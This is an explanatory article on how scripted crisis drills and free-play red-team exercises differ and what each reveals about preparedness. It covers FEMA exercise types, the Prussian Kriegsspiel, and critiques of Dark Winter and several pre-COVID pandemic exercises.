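# Free-play red-team exercises and scripted crisis drills: what each reveals about preparedness

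## What are scripted drills and free-play exercises?

In a crisis exercise, people act out or talk through their response to an emergency that has not happened. Fire brigades, hospitals, ministries, armies and companies all hold them, partly to train staff and partly to find out whether their plans would work. Organisers run them in two broad ways. In a scripted exercise, they fix the main events beforehand, and those events happen whatever the players decide. In free play, each side chooses its own moves within stated rules, and nobody knows the outcome at the start. Free play usually pits a red team, which attacks, against a blue team, which defends or responds. Armies use the term "opposing force" for a unit that plays the enemy in training. Governments and AI developers have begun to rehearse incidents with AI systems too, and they must also choose between scripted exercises and free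 play.

Organisers of both kinds of exercise look for response gaps, the differences between what a plan assumes people can do in a crisis and what they manage to do. For example, a plan may assume that a city can warn its residents within fifteen minutes, but the warning may take longer if the only officer who has the password is away.

### The types of exercise

Much of the vocabulary for exercises comes from the United States, where the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a common method for planning them. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sorts exercises into seven types, four of which consist of discussion. At a seminar, experts explain a plan to an audience that says little. At a workshop, a group writes something, such as a procedure or an agreement between two towns. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an imaginary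 emergency and the players, in their own or assigned roles, say what they would do, without operating anything. A game is a more structured form of play, often between two or more teams, with rules that determine the result of each move.

The other three types are operations-based, meaning people actually carry out the tasks. A drill tests a single function in a single organisation. In a functional exercise, staff at a headquarters or command post work in real time, while the organisers usually only simulate the movement of crews and vehicles. In a full-scale exercise, the crews and vehicles move as well, several agencies take part, and volunteers may play casualties, acting out symptoms listed on cards. FEMA's term "drill" is much narrower than the everyday "crisis drill", which can mean almost any scripted rehearsal.

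### How organisers build one

FEMA's planners set an exercise's objectives before they choose a disaster. Each objective must be specific and measurable. In one of the agency's examples, staff in the fictional town of Central City must receive, write and send out a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it, following the town's emergency plan. The planners then write a scenario, the story of the emergency, that creates the conditions in which players can meet that objective or fail to.

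For an operations-based exercise, the planners then write a master scenario events list, a timed list of everything they intend to happen. Most of its entries are injects, which are news, messages or events that the organisers give the players at planned times. Others are expected actions, which are the responses the planners expect from the players. The control group, which many organisers call the white cell, runs the exercise on the day, releases the injects and enforces the rules. Some of its members sit in a separate room with telephones and speak for everyone who is not taking part, from the governor's office to the local radio station.

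Evaluators record what players do and when. Right after the exercise, the players discuss what went well and badly. Over the following weeks, the evaluators compare what happened with what the plans required and look for the cause of each difference. This whole process is called the after-action review. FEMA wants it to end in a list of corrections, each with a deadline and a person responsible.

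### One inject, from the list to a decision

FEMA gives every entry on the list ten fields. In an illustrative entry for Central City, event number 7 is an inject that arrives by telephone at 09:10 scenario time. A member of the control group, reading a fire dispatcher's lines, tells the duty officer in the town's emergency centre that a lorry has overturned on the ring road and is leaking chlorine. The remaining three fields hold the response the planners expect (a public alert by 09:25), the objective the entry serves, and notes.

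The duty officer answers the phone and must decide whether to send a warning at once on one caller's word or ring the fire commander first to confirm the chemical and the wind direction. Both choices are defensible. An evaluator notes what she does and when. If she sends the alert at 09:16, earlier than the planners expected, the controllers record it and let play continue. If she is still on the phone at 09:20, the controller in charge of the list may release a contingency inject, an extra prompt that planners hold back in case an expected action does not happen. For example, a reporter might call to ask whether people should shut their windows.

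FEMA describes the contingency inject as an additional opportunity to meet the objective, which makes sense for training but makes preparedness harder to measure. Responders to a real spill get no such prompt, so unless the evaluator records that the alert followed one, the after-action report will make Central City look more prepared than it is.

Event 8 then occurs at its scheduled time, whichever choice she made. Her decision affects how well the town copes on paper, but not which event comes next.

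### Three scales, and a fourth

The usual contrast between scripted drills and free-play exercises runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One difference between exercises is whether players describe their actions or carry them out. Someone at a tabletop exercise who says "I would ring the hospital" would not find out if the number were out of date.

Exercises also differ in whether the course of events is fixed or open. If it is open, someone has to decide the effect of each move, using rules, a computer model or a referee's judgement. This is called adjudication. Many exercises mix the two approaches, with organisers fixing the opening and a few large events and leaving the rest to the players. In exercises that FEMA classes as games, planners can script the consequences of a move beforehand or decide them during play.

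The last question is whether the trouble comes from a hazard or a thinking opponent. A thinking opponent sees at least part of the response and changes course because of it. A hazard such as a virus may also change, but not by studying the response plan for weaknesses. *Warfighting* (1997), which sets out the U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine, describes the enemy as "not an inanimate object to be acted upon" but a force with its own objectives and plans. It borrows an image from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, of two wrestlers in a hold, each pushing against the other.

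Whether an exercise is scripted is separate from whether participants talk through their actions or carry them out. Two teams can respond freely to each other's moves in a discussion, while a full-scale exercise with forty ambulances can follow a list of planned events to the minute. A script can also include an enemy that nobody plays. If the planners write that terrorists release a disease in three cities, but nobody plays the terrorists, the terrorists can't react to what the participants do.

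| Exercise | Talking or doing | Course of events | Hazard or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter (2001), a smallpox attack on the United States | Talking | Mostly fixed | Attackers in the story, with nobody playing them |
| Event 201 (2019), a coronavirus pandemic | Talking | Mostly fixed | Hazard |
| Locked Shields (yearly), cyber-attacks on a fictional country | Doing, on simulated networks | Partly open | Red team with some choice of moves |
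| Battle at a US Army training centre | Doing, on the ground | Open within the rules | Opposing force that tries to win |

The army battle is the purest free play of the four and has the most elaborate support. At the Army's centres in California, Louisiana and Germany, a writer for Marine Corps University watched units fight each other while instruments recorded every aspect of the exercise, so that staff could play it back to them afterwards.

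A fourth scale runs from announced to unannounced. Players in all four of these exercises knew that an exercise was coming, though not exactly what would be in it. Under FEMA's method, too, the plan that players receive beforehand gives the objectives but not the scenario. An unannounced exercise can reveal things that no announced exercise will, such as who answers the phone at three in the morning and whether the deputy knows she has that role. But someone may mistake the exercise for a real emergency, so FEMA advises a public announcement before any exercise that passers-by could see.

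### Where free play came from

Armies used free play long before emergency planners began using injects. In the early 1820s a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, developed a new war game, or *Kriegsspiel*, from one his father had made. When he demonstrated it to a group of generals in 1824, Karl von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, exclaimed, "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), within weeks Müffling had obtained a royal order for every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter.

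*A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes the Prussian war game. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms. An umpire told both teams the general situation and gave each its forces and mission. Each turn, the teams gave him written orders, and he could forbid moves he thought unrealistic. The younger Reisswitz had replaced his father's board with a topographical map and added dice, with tables that converted each throw into losses according to the troops, range and ground. After the game, everyone discussed the decisions. The Prussians therefore already had an open course of events, an opponent who made choices, and an after-action review, without sending troops into the field.

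The regiments were less enthusiastic about the game than Müffling. Schuurman relates that the commander of the Twenty-Fourth Infantry prized the king's gift almost as highly as the regimental flag and kept it in storage, and that the regiment stopped playing after one session turned into a drunken brawl. The game became more firmly established only around 1860, and a dispute over adjudication arose as its use spread.

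In 1873 Jakob Meckel, a young officer back from the war with France, argued that the wargame's rules restricted the umpire too much. In his example, three red platoons attack two blue ones across open ground, and blue holds a strong defensive position. If red loses a third of its men on the way, the two sides are equal in number, so the tables give red a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because red's morale would suffer long before it had lost that many men. He proposed resolving an attack in stages and letting the umpire worsen red's odds at each stage as he saw fit. This probably made the game more realistic, but it is very unlikely to have made it faster, and Meckel had also complained that the game was too slow.

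Many war-game players had meanwhile begun "to use (and abuse) the rules to win" and lost sight of the military problem, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, responded by dropping the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. He took his model from the staff ride, in which officers command imaginary troops over real terrain. The umpire decided who had won, but had to explain his reasons to the players in the discussion afterwards.

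Later writers called this the "free" Kriegsspiel, but the name is misleading. Verdy gave the umpire more freedom, while players had been choosing their own moves since Reisswitz. Both versions therefore count as free play and differ only in how the results of the moves are decided. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 Prussian rulebooks published between 1824 and 1903. Sixteen use dice, one leaves the matter to the umpire, and one does without dice. Her list omits Verdy's own book, and a count of rulebooks is a poor guide to how officers actually played, but it is enough to refute the old account in which judgement simply replaced dice.

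Deciding outcomes from tables treats both teams alike and restrains a biased umpire, but clever players learn to exploit the tables. Letting the umpire judge is fast and can take in things like morale, but the result is only as good as the umpire, and Meckel complained that many umpires were bored or incompetent.

### Why the Marines want an opponent

*Warfighting* makes the strongest statement in favour of free play: "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war". Scripted scenarios, which the Marine Corps calls "canned", remove the clash of independent wills that, according to *Warfighting*, war consists of. Another Marine writer, in the Marine Corps Association's *Free Play Training*, describes free play from the trainee's side. The trainee has no instructor guiding him and has to outthink an opponent who he knows is trying to outthink him.

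The sentence is narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest. On the same page, the Marine Corps defends drills for tasks that people must repeat quickly and without variation, such as gun drills and preflight preparations. Sending Central City's alert is arguably such a task. The argument also depends entirely on an opposing will, so it applies to a cyber-attack or a terrorist campaign but hardly at all to an earthquake. A contributor to the *Marine Corps Gazette*, the Corps's professional journal, complained in *Opposition Force 2025* (2019) that people overstate how much the doctrine offers on training against a live opponent, since it spends only a couple of sentences on the subject. The claim is also doctrine, reasoned from the nature of war, and the page gives no measurements to support it.

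Free play, in which both sides choose their own moves, can teach them little if it is poorly adjudicated. A writer for the Marine Corps Association describes squads running around a training area shouting "Bang! Bang!" at each other, with little or no feedback on whether they had hit anything. At the end the leader usually declares the larger squad the winner, even when the smaller one fought with more imagination.

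### What a script is good for

Planners write scripts mainly to cover every objective. FEMA says the events list makes sure the necessary events happen, so that players reach each objective. A free opponent may not test what the planners need tested. If a hospital wants to test its backup generators, for example, the red team may instead spend the whole day stealing patient records because that is easier.

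Scripts also make comparison possible. If ten towns receive the same injects at the same intervals, differences in their results probably reflect differences between the towns. If each town faces a different red team, one may do badly only because its red team was good. Similarly, FEMA asks planners to tie objectives to a common set of capabilities so that an authority can follow its progress from one exercise to the next.

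The cost of an exercise depends mostly on whether participants discuss their actions or carry them out, rather than on whether events are scripted. A tabletop exercise needs a room, a facilitator and a few documents, while a full-scale exercise requires more support than any other type, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. Free play can be done on a small scale. Verdy's version needed a map, two teams and an umpire both teams trusted. Free play looks expensive because people picture it at the scale of the US Army's Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941, which involved around 400,000 soldiers over 3,400 square miles, according to Small Wars Journal.

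## What did Dark Winter reveal, and what had its script settled in advance?

On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council, the group that advises an American president in a crisis, during an imaginary smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own page, credits the idea to John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Staff of Johns Hopkins University's biodefence centre and of ANSER, a research institute, wrote the scenario and ran it. Their script survives as Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), so readers can separate much of what the players did from what the designers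 had decided for them.

### Three meetings in two days

The council met on the evening of 22 June, the next morning, and again around midday. In the scenario, the meetings took place on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002, so each break skipped about a week. The players had come to discuss sending troops to the Persian Gulf, where Iraqi forces stood on the Kuwaiti border, when Nunn announced that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City.

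Injects came as briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Controllers acting as deputies and special assistants gave the briefings. Memos went only to the players whose offices would have received them. The attorney general got a summary of the law on quarantine, federal troops and martial rule, while some satellite intelligence went only to the director of central intelligence. The designers also wrote opening remarks for Nunn and Keating. After the second meeting Nunn held a press conference, and some of the reporters were working journalists.

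| | First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the story | 9 December | 15 December | 22 December |
| Cases in the United States | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | 2,000 in 15 states | 16,000 in 25 states |
| Deaths | None reported | 300 | 1,000, of which 200 from the vaccine |
| Vaccine doses left | 12 million | 1.25 million | None |

At the third meeting, Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, showed the council a chart of how cases might grow by generation, each generation being the people who catch the disease from the one before. The total grew tenfold with each generation, from 3,000 after the first to 30,000 by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January and 3 million by 6 February. A third of the patients would die. She warned in her notes for the slide that the numbers were "highly speculative".

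### What the players could change

The players did have choices. On the first evening, O'Toole offered them three ways to use the 12 million doses. The narrowest, which covered only patients' contacts and key workers, would have left 8.9 million doses in reserve, while the broadest would have left 1.4 million. The council chose the narrow option, known as ring vaccination, and set some doses aside for the armed forces, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a summary of the designers' published analysis.

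At the next morning's briefing, the players learnt that ring vaccination had lasted two days. Political pressure had grown as cases rose, so officials had sent a million doses to each of the first three states and half a million to each of twelve more. The armed forces had 1.75 million. That left 1.25 million doses, fewer than the broadest option would have left on the first evening. The council had chosen the policy that saved the most vaccine, but in the script, officials distributed most of it anyway.

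CIDRAP News reports that the designers worked the players' decisions into the scenario as it went on, and the script contains likely traces of this. All three options had reserved 2.5 million doses for the military. The players thought about 1 million would be enough, and the later briefing gives a figure between the two. The council also ordered a crash programme to make vaccine, and the monthly output that briefers promised rose from 6 million doses at the second meeting to 12 million at the third. It accepted Russia's offer of vaccine, which the briefing put at 4 million doses. But by the third meeting the Russian doses had run out with all the others, and the first new ones were four weeks away, long after the exercise would end.

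Nunn's press conference was due to finish at 11:30, and by one o'clock the third meeting had only half an hour left. Nobody could have recalculated the epidemic in that time, so the maps and case counts were almost certainly prepared beforehand.

In *Unprepared*, a book on how governments came to treat disease as a security emergency, Lakoff writes that no possible decision could have averted disaster in Dark Winter. According to him, the designers studied 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and took their rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. He says they chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because they thought it the most likely. The designers could learn from the players how senior people argue and decide while things get worse, but not whether one decision was better than another, since good and bad choices led to much the same third meeting.

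### An attacker nobody played

The attackers in Dark Winter act once, before play begins, releasing the virus in three shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia around 1 December. After that, the players learn about them only through written reports. At the first meeting, intelligence analysts name Russia, Iraq and China among the states able to mount such an attack and consider Osama bin Laden a less likely culprit. At the second, the FBI director receives an assessment that the attackers have probably already left the country, one memo nearly clears China, and another reports emptied villages around a laboratory near Samarra in Iraq. At the third, an Iraqi defector blames his own government, but no forensic evidence supports his claim.

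Half an hour before the end of the exercise, every player receives a printed message saying that three newspapers have received anonymous letters. The letters demand that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Gulf within a week, and threaten attacks with anthrax, plague and more smallpox. Each includes a genetic fingerprint that matches the strain in the epidemic.

The letters were the attackers' only new action in the two weeks, and they would have come at one o'clock whatever the council had decided about vaccine or the Gulf. No one had to deal with a refusal, because the exercise finished before the week was up.

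The council told the public about its response, and journalists in the scenario reported how little vaccine there was. A thinking opponent following the news could have waited until the stock was gone and then released the virus in a fourth city, attacked the queues outside vaccination clinics, or falsely announced a second release. The briefers raised the possibility of further attacks but judged from the timing of the new cases that there had been none, which was correct in the script.

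Lakoff points out that Dark Winter differed from the exercises it descended from. The political games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran in the 1960s had an enemy who planned, and so did the think tank's crisis simulations in the 1980s. In Dark Winter, he writes, "Nature" was the only opponent, because the organisers wanted officials to look at the country's internal weaknesses and believed nobody could deter the threat. That is a reasonable way to treat a virus, but less so the people who release one and promise to do it again.

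### The lessons, and where each came from

The next year, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, drew seven lessons from what the players had said and done, and from their later testimony and public statements. O'Toole and Inglesby had helped design Dark Winter. The exercise supports some of the lessons better than others.

They concluded that lack of vaccine severely limited what leaders could do and that hospitals could not cope with mass casualties. Both may well have been true of the United States in 2001, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held about 15 million doses for a population of nearly 300 million. But the designers already knew this. Lakoff writes that they built the exercise to draw attention to problems that specialists had identified beforehand, including the number of doses, the lack of systems to track an outbreak,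 and the absence of joint plans between federal and state officials. On these points, Dark Winter vividly presented known gaps rather than discovering new ones.

The lesson about federal and state powers has better evidence behind it. Some of the conflict was scripted, with the governor of Texas closing his border with Oklahoma during the second meeting, but the argument around the table was the players' own. When one player urged the president to take command of the National Guard, which normally answers to the governors, a governor objected that this was not the president's function. The attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Keating warned that he and his fellow governors would not let Washington "make our states leper colonies". He was playing the office he actually held, so his reaction is about as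 close as a tabletop exercise comes to showing what an official would do.

Another finding was that leaders did not understand biological attacks. Several players favoured quarantining whole areas without at first grasping what that would involve, and Keating said afterwards that he had known nothing about a danger that could wreck his state. But the sample was only twelve people, many of whom no longer held office.

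The designers also concluded that a government must win people's trust to stop an epidemic. Nunn said there was "no federal force out there that can require 300 million people" to do what they don't want to. But no members of the public took part. The designers wrote the mobs at the clinics, the riot in Philadelphia that killed two people and the New York family that held off the police with guns for hours, so the exercise can't confirm their assumptions about how frightened people behave.

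### Did one patient infect ten others?

Critics focused on the tenfold growth. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. Patients could not spread the virus until they had symptoms, he said, and by then they usually felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

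In *Appendix I: A Mathematical Review of the Transmission of Smallpox* (2001), four researchers, three of them at the CDC, had reviewed outbreaks from the 1960s and 1970s with records of who infected whom. In most of them, a patient infected fewer than two others on average, and often fewer than one. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, in Somalia in 1977, had contact with 161 people. At least twelve of them were unvaccinated and met him face to face, and none fell ill.

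Yugoslavia was the great exception, with an average of 8 to 11, but even there the tenfold growth did not last. The reviewers' figures imply that the first case led to 11 more, those 11 to 140, and those 140 to only 23, after which the outbreak ended. Two patients infected 54 of the 140, and almost half of all the cases caught the disease in hospital. Meanwhile, the country had vaccinated 18 million people. Dark Winter's chart shows three tenfold increases in a row and no such collapse. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), an article in a journal of medical anthropology, also criticizes the designers for borrowing the epidemic's numbers while ignoring the social conditions in which it spread.

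The designers could answer some of this criticism. An average over a whole outbreak includes patients who fell ill after the authorities stepped in, so it understates how fast the disease spreads before anyone notices it. Far fewer people were immune in 2001 than in the 1960s. The reviewers thought the rate after a deliberate release might exceed two, though they saw no reliable way to show it. Later modellers have often used higher figures. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* assumes that each patient would infect 6.87 others in a population without immunity, a figure taken from an earlier estimate of between 4.52 and 10.1. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible. A rate of ten therefore seems to be at the very top of the defensible range for the first weeks, and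 well above it for later weeks unless every countermeasure fails.

According to CIDRAP News, the briefers in Dark Winter told the council that they expected to contain the epidemic, and that 3 million cases would follow only if no more vaccine arrived and nobody could impose broad containment measures. O'Toole and her colleagues wrote that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models", and the Center for Health Security now introduces the exercise as a teaching resource with fictional inputs. These caveats are a fair defence of the final chart, but they don't cover a slide shown to the players on the first evening, which put the number of people a single case had historically infected at 13 to 20. The slide carried no warning, and it misstated the record.

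In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) modelled a release that infects 100 people, with a transmission rate of three new infections per case. They assumed that the authorities would step in a month later. If officials isolated a quarter of the visibly sick each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third, the outbreak would take about a year to stop and cause some 4,200 cases. Isolating half of the sick each day would end it without any vaccine, although the researchers doubted that a government could enforce this. They judged a stockpile of 40 million doses adequate.

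The gap between 4,200 cases and 3 million does not by itself refute Dark Winter, because the two attacks differ in size. Dark Winter began with 3,000 infected people, thirty times as many, and in the CDC model the number of cases rises in proportion to the number first infected. Starting with 3,000 infections, the same moderate transmission rate and countermeasures would give about 126,000 cases. Past outbreaks took a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case to stop, which would mean some 270 million doses. This estimate is rough, since the median comes from outbreaks of fewer than 250 cases, and health workers would probably use far fewer doses per patient in a large epidemic. Even so, 12 million doses would very likely have fallen short with a transmission rate of three. The 3 million cases depend on the transmission rate, while the vaccine shortage depends at least as much on the size of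 the attack, which the designers also chose but which has attracted less criticism.

### Lower rates in Atlantic Storm

Some of the same people ran a second smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, on 14 January 2005. It was a tabletop exercise in which players took the parts of European and North American leaders. In the scenario, terrorists struck several of the world's busiest transport hubs on one day, starting with Istanbul, Frankfurt and Rotterdam and reaching Los Angeles airport and New York's Penn Station by the afternoon or evening. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* called the scale a worst case and the rate of spread relatively conservative.

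The designers now assumed that each patient in the first generation would infect three others. For later generations, the briefing slides kept by the Center for Health Security (2022) give a rate of 0.25 new infections per patient, to allow for vaccination and other control measures. A thousand first cases would lead to 3,000 new cases and then 750, so the epidemic would shrink within weeks. In Dark Winter, the same thousand would have led to 10,000 and then 100,000.

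These numbers are much easier to defend, but they did not make the exercise more open. The drop to 0.25 assumes that the leaders respond well, and the designers fixed it before the leaders met. UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005), a note for the exercise's observers, acknowledges that the designers needed the figures for a closing video showing one possible outcome, and that the players might have chosen different actions than expected. Dark Winter's script had the response fail and Atlantic Storm's had it succeed, so the players in neither exercise could find out what their own decisions would have done.

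### From the exercise to smallpox policy

Nunn described Dark Winter to a House committee on 23 July 2001, seven weeks before the attacks of 11 September. That autumn someone posted anthrax to media companies and politicians, and the exercise looked prophetic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) said it "had become a real specter for America". Lakoff records that its promoters used a video of the simulated outbreak to brief Vice President Dick Cheney, the homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. After seeing the video, one committee chairman asked his staff how the country had got the epidemic under control, and they told him that it hadn't.

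The vaccine order is the clearest measure of what changed. Dark Winter did not start it, because the script already included a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with first deliveries due in 2004. By March 2002, nine months after the exercise, the manufacturer, Acambis, had a contract for 209 million. The September attacks and the anthrax letters also fell within those months, so nobody can say how much of the fivefold increase would have happened without the exercise. According to the History News Network, Inglesby argues that the exercises, together with fresh memories of the 2001 attacks, encouraged Congress to act. The same article connects the exercises with a 2006 law on pandemic preparedness. Inglesby helped lead both exercises, so he is not a neutral witness.

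Dark Winter was also cited in the debate over whom to vaccinate before any attack. The government planned voluntary vaccination for 10.5 million people, in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, had referred to Dark Winter several times. The magazine wrote that the exercise "predicts" up to 3 million infected, without the conditions its designers had attached. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers and then only the contacts of actual patients. The number of people who volunteered was closer to his figure than to the government's.

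The federal government also paid for more exercises, including a nationwide programme that RAND designed and ran for the CDC. The spending probably did not close the gaps. An article reprinted in the Simons Center's *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) reviewed the American response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 and concluded that the country still had not learnt the lessons of Dark Winter.

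## Did scripted pandemic exercises foresee what went wrong in COVID-19?

Between October 2016 and October 2019, officials and researchers in Britain and the United States held four large scripted pandemic exercises: Cygnus, Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201. COVID-19 broke out within three months of the last one, so researchers can compare the problems players faced with what happened next, which they could not do for Dark Winter. The players had already met many of the problems of 2020, but officials had solved few of them. However, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that no exercise in Britain had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

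### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, fifteen people from business, government and public health met in a New York hotel to play the members of an emergency board. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise, which the centre hosted with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The players included George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and managers from Lufthansa, the parcel company UPS and the Marriott hotel chain. Nearly 130 invited guests watched, and anyone else could follow online. According to Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?*, the World Health Organization responds to roughly 200 epidemics each year, and the exercise was named for an imaginary 201st.

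The organisers' published scenario begins on pig farms in Brazil, where a new coronavirus has passed from bats to pigs to people. The virus resembles the one behind SARS, which spread from China in 2002 and 2003, but it is much harder to stop because people with mild symptoms pass it on. It spreads to every country, according to a Johns Hopkins article that LittleSis' *Event 201* reprints. There is no vaccine in the first year, and the scenario ends after 18 months with 65 million people dead.

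The players in Event 201 held four discussions, on medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and public information. News broadcasts and briefings from people acting as staff introduced each topic. The organisers had recorded the broadcasts beforehand, so the players' decisions about travel could not change the news they heard next. Eric Toner, who led the exercise, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* that the centre's exercises were "primarily educational tools". The centre distinguishes Event 201 from exercises that test an organisation's procedures. The board was imaginary and had no plan, so the exercise could illustrate known weaknesses in the world's defences but could hardly uncover a gap in anyone's response plan.

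On 17 January 2020 the three hosts published seven recommendations in *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). They wanted governments to plan with companies how to use private transport, supplies and communications in a pandemic, to enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, and to keep travel and trade going. They also called for more money to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments and tests. They wanted businesses to press for better preparation, and international bodies to get ready to soften the economic damage. They asked governments and companies to give more priority to countering false information.

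Event 201's advice on travel has held up worst. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) came out in November 2026, and LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* quotes Hallett's conclusion that Britain missed an opportunity by not imposing widespread border controls at the outset. The hosts of Event 201 objected mainly to restrictions that governments impose out of fear, so their position doesn't flatly contradict hers. But a player who came away believing that borders should stay open had learnt something that Hallett thinks was wrong for February 2020.

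Event 201 neither predicted nor caused the pandemic. A week after publishing their advice on false information, the organisers had to answer questions about whether they had known the pandemic was coming. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (24 January 2020), they wrote that they had modelled a fictional coronavirus pandemic, "but we explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". They added that they were not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus, and that the inputs for their fictional virus were not similar to it.

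Nobody at a tabletop exercise handles a virus. The choice of a coronavirus is also easy to explain, because SARS and MERS, a deadlier relative that appeared in 2012, had made the family an obvious candidate. In Hallett's view, another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable. Event 201 would also have been a poor forecast. Countries had reported just over 7 million deaths by March 2024, although the true number is probably far higher. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, within a year of the first known cases.

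### Clade X and Crimson Contagion

The same Johns Hopkins centre had held Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* describes a day-long tabletop exercise in which ten prominent security and public health figures played American government leaders at National Security Council meetings. The virus was a parainfluenza, which flu vaccines do not protect against. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) describes a scenario in which Germany quickly isolates its patients while Venezuelan authorities deny there is an outbreak. In the scenario, a fringe group had engineered the virus, but as in Dark Winter, nobody played the attackers. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* gives the final toll in its title.

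The main technical lesson the Clade X organisers drew was that the United States must be able to produce a vaccine against an unknown virus in months rather than years. Scientists did this in 2020, but they relied on research that began long before the exercise, so the exercise deserves little of the credit.

Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019, tested actual procedures. It ended with a four-day functional exercise for federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and planners projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. The department's draft after-action report, which *The New York Times* made public in March 2020, recorded confusion over which federal agency was in charge, muddled equipment requests from the states,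 and too little domestic capacity to make masks and other protective gear.

The draft was dated October 2019, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19. That was perhaps enough time for officials to settle who was in charge, but not enough to build a mask industry.

### Cygnus and a smaller exercise called Alice

Britain had more time, having held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee in which ministers manage national emergencies. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

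The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons. The health service, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand fast enough. Departments had planned separately, and many participants relied on their memory of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of opening the plans. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The Cygnus assessment was much closer to the truth than an international index of health security published three years later, which ranked Britain second in the world overall and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic.

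One of the exercise's most useful results was unscripted. The planners had scripted a request from officials for the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, on the argument that this would save more lives overall. He refused. Officials then wrote new protocols for such decisions, because it had become clear that a minister was usually the wrong person to make them.

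Eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 contacts to trace. Participants asked how South Korea had dealt with its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and debated whether to isolate contacts at home, in hotels or at special sites. They agreed on twelve actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

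### Findings and events compared

The British entries below come from Hallett's account, which also covers several smaller exercises. "Fixed" means that officials completed the work, not necessarily that it proved adequate in 2020.

| Outcome | Gap | Where it came up | By or during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and fixed | No emergency law ready for a severe pandemic | Cygnus | Officials had a draft bill, and Parliament passed a coronavirus law in March 2020 |
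| Found and fixed | No good way to decide who gets intensive care when beds run out | Cygnus | New protocols |
| Found and fixed, on a small scale | Hospitals could cope with one Ebola patient but not several | Ebola exercise, 2015 | Four new centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total |
| Found and not acted on | Social care could not absorb patients moved out of hospital | Cygnus | Work still unfinished in June 2020 |
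| Found and not acted on | No plan for quarantining people exposed to a new virus | Alice | No plan, and no paper on South Korea |
| Found and not acted on | Supply and fitting of protective equipment | Shipshape (2003, on SARS) and two Scottish exercises in 2016 | Local shortages, and staff using the wrong equipment |
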